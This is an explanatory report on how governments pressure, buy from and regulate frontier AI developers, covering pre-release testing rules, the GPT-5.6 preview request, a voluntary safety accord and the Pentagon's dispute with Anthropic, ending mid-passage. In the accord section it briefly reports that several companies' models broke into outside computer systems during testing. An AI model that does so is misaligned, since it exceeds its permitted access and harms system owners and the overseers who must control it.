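# Private AI firms and the state: how governments direct, compel and depend on frontier AI companies

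## Who builds frontier AI and what states want from it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few firms that build them. The models write software, analyse documents, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Private companies build almost all of them, chiefly in the United States and China. Governments want to use these models, restrain them or own part of the companies behind them, and the companies need things that only governments can grant. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) describes how this splits control. States keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves, while a few companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it.

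### The companies

Five American developers lead the field. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind makes Gemini and Anthropic makes Claude. The other two are Meta Superintelligence Labs, part of Facebook's owner, and SpaceXAI, the AI business that Elon Musk's SpaceX gained by buying his start-up xAI. They can be compared by computing power, or "compute". *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates compute in H100 equivalents. This unit is the number of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common AI processor, that would do the same work.

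| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
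| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. All five have kept growing since. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Further up the supply chain, Nvidia designs most AI chips. A government that cannot influence a developer directly may therefore be able to do so through its cloud provider or chip supplier.

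China has the other large group of developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. US organisations released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones released 30, according to Quartz. Few developers are based elsewhere. France has Mistral, and the Gulf monarchies have state-backed companies such as Saudi Arabia's Humain and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX.

### Why private capital paid

Governments used to own the largest machines. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, which the US Department of Energy ran for many kinds of science and which cost about $200 million. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and a hardware cost of about $7 billion. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on some 500 machines from those years. The private share of their total computing power rose from under 40% to about 80%,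 while the share that governments and universities owned fell from about 60% to about 15%. (Owners from both sectors shared the rest.)

The dataset covers only 10–20% of world capacity, and governments disclose their machines more readily than companies do, so the true shift may have been larger. Epoch AI's later ownership count does not divide compute into public and private, but if five companies held 71% of it at the end of 2025, the private share was at least 71%.

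Price explains only part of this. A government that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on defence could have bought a $7 billion machine. Pilz and colleagues point instead to commercial returns. In the early 2020s, products such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot showed that large models could earn money. Investors paid for bigger machines, which produced better models, which attracted more users and investment, a cycle that public laboratories lacked. The performance of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones. Over six years, that compounds to nearly 400-fold against less than 50-fold.

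Private investment in AI has since grown well beyond government spending. US private investment in AI companies reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). That is fourteen times the roughly $20.4 billion that Stanford HAI estimates US public contracts and grants for AI totalled from 2013 to 2024.

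China's private AI investment was only $12.4 billion in 2025, but comparing private investment alone overstates the American lead. Chinese authorities also invest through guidance funds, which are state-run and seek both profit and policy goals. These funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That 24-year total is still less than one year of American private investment.

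None of these totals includes what the big technology companies spend on their own data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect their capital spending to total $720–740 billion in 2026, according to the industry commentator Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts that at nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Much of it serves advertising, search and cloud customers. Epoch AI estimate that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers.

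Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 in the largest stock-market debut on record, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). That is about four times the value of the US government's AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. Anthropic needed the money, as it had a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026).

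"Private" here means that the state does not own or control the firm, though state money may still be involved. State-backed MGX, for example, is a partner in Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced at the White House in January 2025 with plans to invest up to $500 billion. States are returning to the field, but mostly as sponsors and customers. Governments outside the United States sponsor what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", computing projects that serve a national interest. These made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies rather than states appear to own most of them. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the Washington think tank CNAS, governments announced more AI infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

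### What states want

Military and intelligence agencies want the models for their own work. The US Department of War (the Pentagon, called the Department of Defense until September 2025) can use them to sift intelligence, plan operations, and find flaws in software. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber tools among the ways AI firms add to a state's power.

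Finance and industry ministries want economic growth. In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Department of Energy to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Such growth can also make a state dependent, and Singh and Reuel cite Singapore, where technology contributed 17.7% of national output in 2024 and the economy now depends closely on the internal policies of foreign companies.

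Governments fear some AI capabilities, above all skill at hacking and at making biological weapons. Officials want to know about these before a model is released and to decide who gets access. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for such dangers. Official interest in these dangers had cooled by 2025, when an international summit series that began with a focus on safety turned to promoting AI. Chesterman sees signs that concern about cybersecurity began to reverse this in mid-2026, after Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills.

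Political control of content is a fourth aim. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese rules require labels on AI-generated material. Elected governments have views about content too. In July 2025 the White House ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

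Finally, states want to keep the technology from rivals. In the United States this is mainly the job of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which decides whether to license exports of advanced chips.

These aims conflict. Keeping chips from a rival country reduces sales for a government's own firms. A military customer may want fewer restrictions on a model while a government safety tester wants more. Because different agencies pursue different aims, a company can face opposing demands from the same government at the same time.

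### What firms need

Frontier AI developers need electricity first. Colossus drew about 300 megawatts in 2025, and on the trend that Pilz and colleagues measured, the largest system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Money alone cannot secure that much power, because a developer also needs land, building permits and a grid connection, all of which public authorities control or regulate. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models data-centre investment as depending most on how long it takes to get power, with energy prices and tax incentives secondary. If that is right, governments that issue permits quickly have more to offer developers than those that provide generous subsidies.

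Access to chips also depends on governments, which license exports and can favour some buyers. Firms need governments to grant visas because the pool of top researchers is small and international. Government contracts bring income and prestige, though on the figures above they are a small part of the money in AI.

Companies also want legal certainty. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for using its articles in training, and until courts or legislatures settle such questions, no developer knows what its training data will end up costing. In the United States, it is also unclear who will make the rules. State legislatures passed a record number of AI bills in 2025, and in December the president issued an order that sought to curb them.

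The last need is protection from theft. A trained model is a set of files, called "weights", and a thief who copies them gets the product of a very expensive training run almost for free. Foreign intelligence services are among the most likely thieves, and a company lacks a state's counter-intelligence capabilities and means of retaliation.

Each of these needs gives a government something to grant or withhold. Singh and Reuel note, for example, that a state could restrain a firm by cutting it off from the grid, or by threatening to. The state might not be able to carry out such a threat, however, or cope with the consequences.

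### State capacity

State capacity is a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions, which takes expertise, information, money and enforcement. In his 1984 essay *The Autonomous Power of the State*, the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two ways a state can be strong. Despotic power is the range of decisions rulers can make without negotiating with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the ability to carry out decisions across the territory. A state can have much of one and little of the other. For example, an emperor may decree whatever he likes but lack the officials to enforce it in a distant province. A modern democracy has to bargain over every tax, but it then collects the tax from nearly everyone.

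For AI, the distinction is between making a decision about a firm and making that decision work. A president who could seize a developer overnight would have despotic power. But to keep the models running and improving, the government would still need the engineers, who could resign, and the computing power, which may belong to another company.

Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course*, observes that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them. He also describes what a public service must do to leave its cloud provider: rewrite applications, move large datasets, replace the systems that check users' identities and train staff on new tools. A ministry can therefore have the legal right to change supplier but be unable to do so without interrupting the service.

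### Coercion, persuasion and payment

Coercion is getting a firm to act by threatening to make it worse off if it refuses, whether or not anyone invokes a law. Persuasion changes the firm's mind about what is wise or right, and payment makes it better off for agreeing. If a government wants a developer to delay a release, officials could persuade the company to wait by showing it evidence that the model can break into hospital networks. They could pay it to wait by offering a contract that covers the cost of the delay. Or they could coerce it by warning that it will have trouble getting its next export licence if it releases the model.

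The hard cases depend on what the proposed consequence is "worse" than. In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick compared it with the normal and expected course of events. On that test, a warning that the government will not renew a contract is a threat if the government routinely renews such contracts. If every renewal is an open competition, the warning is closer to the withdrawal of an offer. Companies and officials often disagree about what is normal.

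### The levers

A state has six main means of moving a firm. In rough order of force, they are:

1. Request: officials ask a firm to do something, and the law lets it decline.
2. Purchase: a government pays for a product or service and writes its own terms into the contract.
3. Order: officials use a legal power to compel a particular firm to produce something, give help or hand over information.
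4. Export control: a government forbids firms to send a technology abroad, or share it with foreign persons, without permission.
5. Ownership: the state holds shares or special rights in a firm and uses them to influence its decisions from within.
6. Regulation: a legislature or agency places standing duties on every firm of a certain kind and punishes breaches.

The ranking has exceptions. A small stake without voting rights constrains a company less than one binding order does, and an unenforced regulation may constrain it less than a phone call from the president.

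One act can also combine several levers. The American procurement order of July 2025 was a purchasing rule that bound federal agencies, and any developer could ignore it by giving up federal sales. For a company that already had such sales, it was also a warning that they could end. If a developer trains one model for all its customers, a condition the government sets as a buyer can change the answers everyone else receives, much as a content regulation would.

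## Requests and voluntary agreements

Firms can lawfully refuse a government request, but in 2026 the US government used requests to influence which organisations could use a new AI model first and how long everyone else waited. This is informal pressure, or jawboning, in which officials press a private party to act without a binding order.

### How a request works

The pressure a request puts on a firm depends largely on who makes it. A White House adviser may have no power to fine or license anyone, but colleagues in other departments award contracts, open investigations and decide on export licences. The firm cannot know how closely these officials coordinate, so it has to assume that they may use these powers to support the request.

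The firm then weighs the risks of refusing against the benefits of agreeing. Refusal might lead to a lost contract, a slower licence or a formal order with harsher terms, while agreement might earn goodwill or a say in rules that officials are still writing. The firm may also share the officials' concerns. A developer that already worries about hackers misusing its model, for example, loses little by delaying its release for two weeks. Outsiders can rarely tell which motive decided the firm's answer.

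Firms usually make modest concessions, such as a delay, a shorter customer list or early access for government testers. These often harm a firm less than a fight with officials it will soon need again.

Requests are harder for courts to review than orders, partly because a request may be made only by phone, leaving no document for a judge to read. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which in most cases lets courts review only "final agency action", meaning a settled decision with legal consequences. Formally, a request that the firm could have declined has no legal consequences.

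An early case came in April 2026, when the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to expand access to Mythos, the company's model with strong hacking skills, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic was giving the model only to selected organisations and planned to add about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120. The public learned of the White House's opposition from press reports, one of which relied on an anonymous official.

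### The executive order of 2 June

The Biden administration made voluntary testing arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026 the Trump administration reached broader agreements for companies to share models with the government before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials wanted more and spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve a drug before anyone can sell it.

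Politico published a draft order on 22 May, but the president shelved it amid infighting over how strict and how mandatory the testing should be. He signed a nearly identical text on 2 June (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The main change was to how long the government gets with a model. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to the Washington lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final text also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the framework's drafters must consult.

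Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to do two things. They had to create classified benchmarks, or tests, of hacking ability. A model that passes a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it has. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

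1. ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
3. work with the government to choose "trusted partners", the organisations that get the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", although press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. The government gets the model first, then the partners, then the public. Since the order does not limit how long the partner stage can last, a developer that follows every step could keep a model from the public for much longer than 30 days.

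The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot cite that section as a source of licensing power, but they keep the powers that other laws give them. Later in June, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

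Under a closing clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If officials kept a model for 60 days instead of 30, the developer could not sue for breach of the order. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called the scheme "voluntary in form" but pointed to the substantial institutions it sets up, including the NSA's benchmarks and the review period.

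### The GPT-5.6 request

OpenAI had its next model, GPT-5.6, ready before the framework existed and had been showing it to officials for about a month. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The next day it emerged that the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy had asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A person familiar with the matter said officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

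OpenAI complied on 26 June and gave access to about 20 organisations. Accounts of the government's part in choosing them differ. According to Quartz (2026), Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Officials had a veto if they approved each organisation, but not if they only received a list.

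In the same announcement, OpenAI objected that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It had agreed because it saw this as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It also reported that the model fell short of the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI nevertheless gave its own reasons for a gradual release: the model was a large step up, and benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use it.

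The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". This is accurate as a matter of law, but OpenAI had wanted a wider release and held back until officials had finished their testing.

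According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies on the day OpenAI began its limited preview. That was five times as many organisations as OpenAI could serve. There may have been good reasons for the difference, since officials had already spent two weeks dealing with Anthropic over its withdrawn models, but without published criteria, neither company's customers could check whether it was justified.

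### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

In July the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, the software-flaw clearinghouse that the June order had called for. It checks and ranks the flaws that companies and agencies report, and coordinates the repairs. The announcement mentions no role for it in deciding who may use a model.

Anthropic chose who could use Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. CNBC's sources said both partner lists would now need explicit government approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

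According to Quartz (2026), the claim about Gold Eagle comes from one unnamed person, and the June order gives the clearinghouse no such task. But the official's denial concerned releases, while CNBC's report concerned partner lists, and the order does let the government help select trusted partners through the voluntary framework. Officials were therefore plausibly vetting partners that summer, as they had with GPT-5.6. There is much weaker evidence that they did so through Gold Eagle, or that a company would have faced consequences for ignoring them.

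### The unpublished framework

The framework was due by 1 August. On 4 August officials presented it at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the administration said it had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

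Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended the meeting or heard about it. Nolan (2026) pieced together the main terms in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but one source said it defines neither phrase clearly. Under the framework, developers should submit a version close to launch. Officials from several agencies then examine it for up to 30 days in a secure setting that logs all access. During that time, the developer's own employees may have only limited use of it.

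The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Their developers avoid a delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. The framework also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials. The government could hardly ask for early access to those models, and once a developer has published the weights, there is no partner list to control.

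People with opposing views on regulation objected to the arrangement. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that favours stricter rules, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only the companies know its contents. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework.

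Secrecy makes it hard to tell how the government has handled later models. Google announced on 21 July that officials had received early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. In late September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, citing its own safety concerns. For releases such as GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, the public depends on the developer or an official to disclose whether a review took place, how long it lasted and what changed as a result.

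### The White House Accord

On 29 September the president and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Several of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during testing. The June order had dealt with the release of individual models, whereas the accord concerns how the companies supervise themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out its four layers:

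1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

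The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out. Trump called it "morally binding". Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. The companies had already taken or promised some of the steps, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

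Experts disagreed about the agreement's worth. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the public should place so much trust in companies to police themselves. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the signatories, called it only "a start", while the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, credited Trump's leadership for companies "accepting responsibility", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

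The original text had no dates. On 3 December, after the companies met a task force that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, the White House published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed them:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
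| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Present a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet and review compliance |

Dates make the promises easier to check. Meta, for example, has until New Year to hire an auditor. But it could meet that deadline just by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The last commitment is only to "aim" for a meeting.

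The accord may still have some indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them about its controls. Both routes require a statement specific enough to be false, such as "We have hired an auditor." A promise of "robust internal controls" is vaguer, and a company could claim that many different practices satisfy it.

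### Persuasion and coercion in US law

American courts have dealt with informal pressure mainly under the First Amendment, which bars the government from suppressing speech. Officials may argue, criticise and make requests, but they may not use threats to make a private company silence someone they could not lawfully silence themselves.

The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles that it considered unfit for young people. It had no power to ban a book or fine anyone. In its notices, the commission thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation but also mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited distributors to ask what they had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The Supreme Court held the scheme unconstitutional because people do not lightly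 disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a financial regulator. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, had told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easier on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with the group. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, was coercion. They endorsed four questions as a guide, none of them decisive alone:

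1. What words and tone did the official use?
2. Did the official have regulatory authority over the firm?
3. Did the firm take the message as a threat?
4. Did the message refer to adverse consequences?

In the third case, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court held, by six votes to three, that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case, so it did not decide whether the officials had acted unlawfully. A plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would remedy. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had begun doing so before many of the contacts with officials, so the users could not link particular removals to particular officials. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order against future pressure,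 they also had to show that such pressure was likely to harm them again. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that at least one user had shown enough to establish standing, and warned that officials would learn that sufficiently sophisticated coercion can escape review.

In all three cases, someone other than the business under pressure from officials sued. Publishers sued over the pressure on distributors, the NRA over the pressure on insurers, and users and states over the pressure on platforms. The *Bantam* court recognised that a distributor that loses a few titles may not lose enough money to make a lawsuit worthwhile. An AI developer has further reasons not to sue, because it needs officials' cooperation for its next model and a lawsuit can easily last longer than the delay it challenges. Anthropic did sue the Pentagon in 2026, but over a formal designation that shut it out of defence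 work.

### Was the GPT-5.6 request coercive?

The known facts about wording favour the government. OpenAI itself described a "request", and no one has reported an official using threatening language. However, Altman's phrase about approval "customer by customer" counts against the government, because approval usually implies the power to refuse.

The officials' authority favours a finding of coercion. The two White House offices that made the request advise the president and do not license products, but Altman had also spoken to Lutnick, whose department had forced Anthropic's models off the market earlier that month. The Rhode Island commission also had no formal power, and it lost its case because it could call on officials who did.

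OpenAI's reaction is harder to interpret. Its remark about "the strongest path to broader availability" implies it expected that refusing would make a wide release slower or less certain. But it had started working with officials before the action against Anthropic, and it also had its own reasons for wanting a phased release. A court would want to see OpenAI's internal messages to judge its motives.

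There are also no reports that officials mentioned adverse consequences for refusing. A plaintiff's lawyer would reply that they did not need to, since every developer had just seen what happened to Anthropic. A judge could accept that argument, but would then have to treat a recent act against one company as a standing threat to its competitors. That would make it difficult for any agency with real powers to ask companies for anything.

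Whether the request was coercive is a close question under the four factors, and authority is the strongest one for a plaintiff. The case would probably fail anyway, because Vullo was accused of punishing a group for its views, while the officials in June were worried about a model's ability to hack. OpenAI could argue that releasing a model is a form of speech, but courts have not settled that, and a judge might see the request as a product safety measure.

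A customer shut out of the preview could link the limits to officials much more easily than the users in *Murthy* could, because OpenAI stated publicly that it had limited access at the government's request. The government would answer that OpenAI planned a gradual release anyway. A bigger obstacle is that the limits ended after 13 days, so the customer would have to show that the limits were likely to return. Money damages would also be hard to get. The NRA sued a state official under a civil rights statute that does not cover federal officials acting under federal law, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to allow damages suits against federal officers for First Amendment retaliation.

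### The case for and against requests

The main argument for requests is speed. OpenAI limited its launch within about a day of the first reports of the request, faster than Congress could have passed a law. By early December, Congress had still not passed one for frontier models. If a model can help criminals hack hospitals, a government that waits for legislation will act only after the harm has happened.

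Requests are also easy to adjust or end. Officials allowed the public release of GPT-5.6 once testing finished, whereas a statute written around one model's abilities might have been out of date before the next release. Voluntary cooperation gives the government expertise it lacks. OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to explain their model, and a company fighting an order in court would have been less forthcoming.

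The harm falls mostly on people excluded from the discussions. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies heard the August briefing on the framework. A smaller developer cannot prepare for a threshold it has never seen, and a hospital left off a partner list has nobody to appeal to. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the delays do any good. Axios reported that the government ran extra tests on GPT-5.6, but it did not report that the tests found a flaw.

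Unequal treatment would be a danger even if every official acted in good faith. When officials decide case by case without giving reasons, a company that has quarrelled with the administration cannot tell whether a decision against it was based on security or a grudge, and a favoured company's rivals will suspect favouritism. Developers then have reason to work at staying in favour, which may not improve security.

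The strongest argument for secrecy is that published thresholds could show attackers which abilities the government fears and help developers tune their models to pass. This justifies classifying the tests, as the June order does, but not hiding who conducts a review, how long it may last or how a company gets onto a partner list. The order does not require officials to hide any of this. They could put each request in writing, with a reason and an end date, and publish it once the model is out. OpenAI would still have waited 13 days, but the public would have learned the reason.

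## Government purchasing and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company that turns down a government request can usually keep its contracts. Officials have more leverage when they are buying, because they can write what they want into the contract and buy from someone else if the company refuses. In early 2026 the Pentagon went further: after Anthropic refused a contract term it had demanded, it declared the company a risk to national security and barred contractors from using Anthropic's models on Pentagon work. A federal court in California has since struck down one set of penalties, while an appeals court in Washington has upheld another under a different statute.

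### How a buyer controls a supplier

A buyer's control comes mostly from the contract. AI developers normally sell under a usage policy that lists forbidden uses, and a large customer can ask them to shorten the list, add security requirements or build a special version. How much the customer gets depends on how much the developer wants the sale and how many rivals offer something similar.

Security clearances strengthen the government's position. A company cannot work on classified projects until officials have vetted it, and a cloud product needs a security certification before an agency can put it on its network. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government controls how much competition cleared companies face by deciding whom to clear,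 and it can end a company's classified business by withdrawing its clearance.

An agency that is unhappy with a supplier can let the contract lapse or terminate it. To keep the company out of future contracts, officials normally use suspension or debarment. These require a cause, such as fraud or serious failure to perform, and the company gets notice and a chance to reply. Congress created a faster route, the supply-chain risk designation, for suppliers that might plant spyware or sabotage a system. The designation is a finding that a supplier's products could endanger national security systems.

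A Pentagon ban on one AI developer also binds defence contractors, because they build AI models into the products they sell to the Pentagon. A contractor that uses the same model for military and civilian work may find it easier to drop the developer altogether than to maintain separate tools for each. After the Washington ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider doing so, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

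### The order on "woke AI"

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model gives accurate answers and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not favour what the order calls "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

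If an agency ends a contract because a model breaks the principles, the vendor pays the cost of removing the model, provided the vendor has had time to fix the problem.

So far agencies have applied the order mainly through paperwork. In December 2025 the White House budget office told them to write the principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. Vendors must supply a usage policy, a summary of how the model works and where it fails, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. They do not have to hand over a model's weights or pass a standard test of political balance.

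Without such a test, the outcome depends largely on the official who judges the model. In August 2025 the consumer group Public Citizen and its allies argued that xAI's Grok, which had recently produced antisemitic posts, failed the order's standard. The next month, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for civilian agencies, still agreed to offer Grok for 42 cents per agency. President Trump later called Anthropic "woke", but the Pentagon did not use this order to exclude the company.

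In March 2026 the GSA proposed a contract clause that would have combined the neutrality principles with a right for the government to use a model for any lawful purpose. That right was already the main issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### From the 2025 agreement to "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The terms let them use the models to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Throughout, the terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could identify a target and launch a strike on its own.

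Anthropic's relationship with the government grew despite both prohibitions. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August Anthropic and the GSA announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The California court found that the Pentagon had not identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control. He also argued that surveillance law predates AI and does not account for how much a model could piece together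 about Americans.

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, kept exchanging drafts. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

A separate incident made the talks harder. US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and press reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about how Anthropic's technology was used in the operation. Michael later wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and Amodei told the department that he had no objection to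 that use.

### The ultimatum and the penalties

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions.

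Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The penalties followed over the next week:

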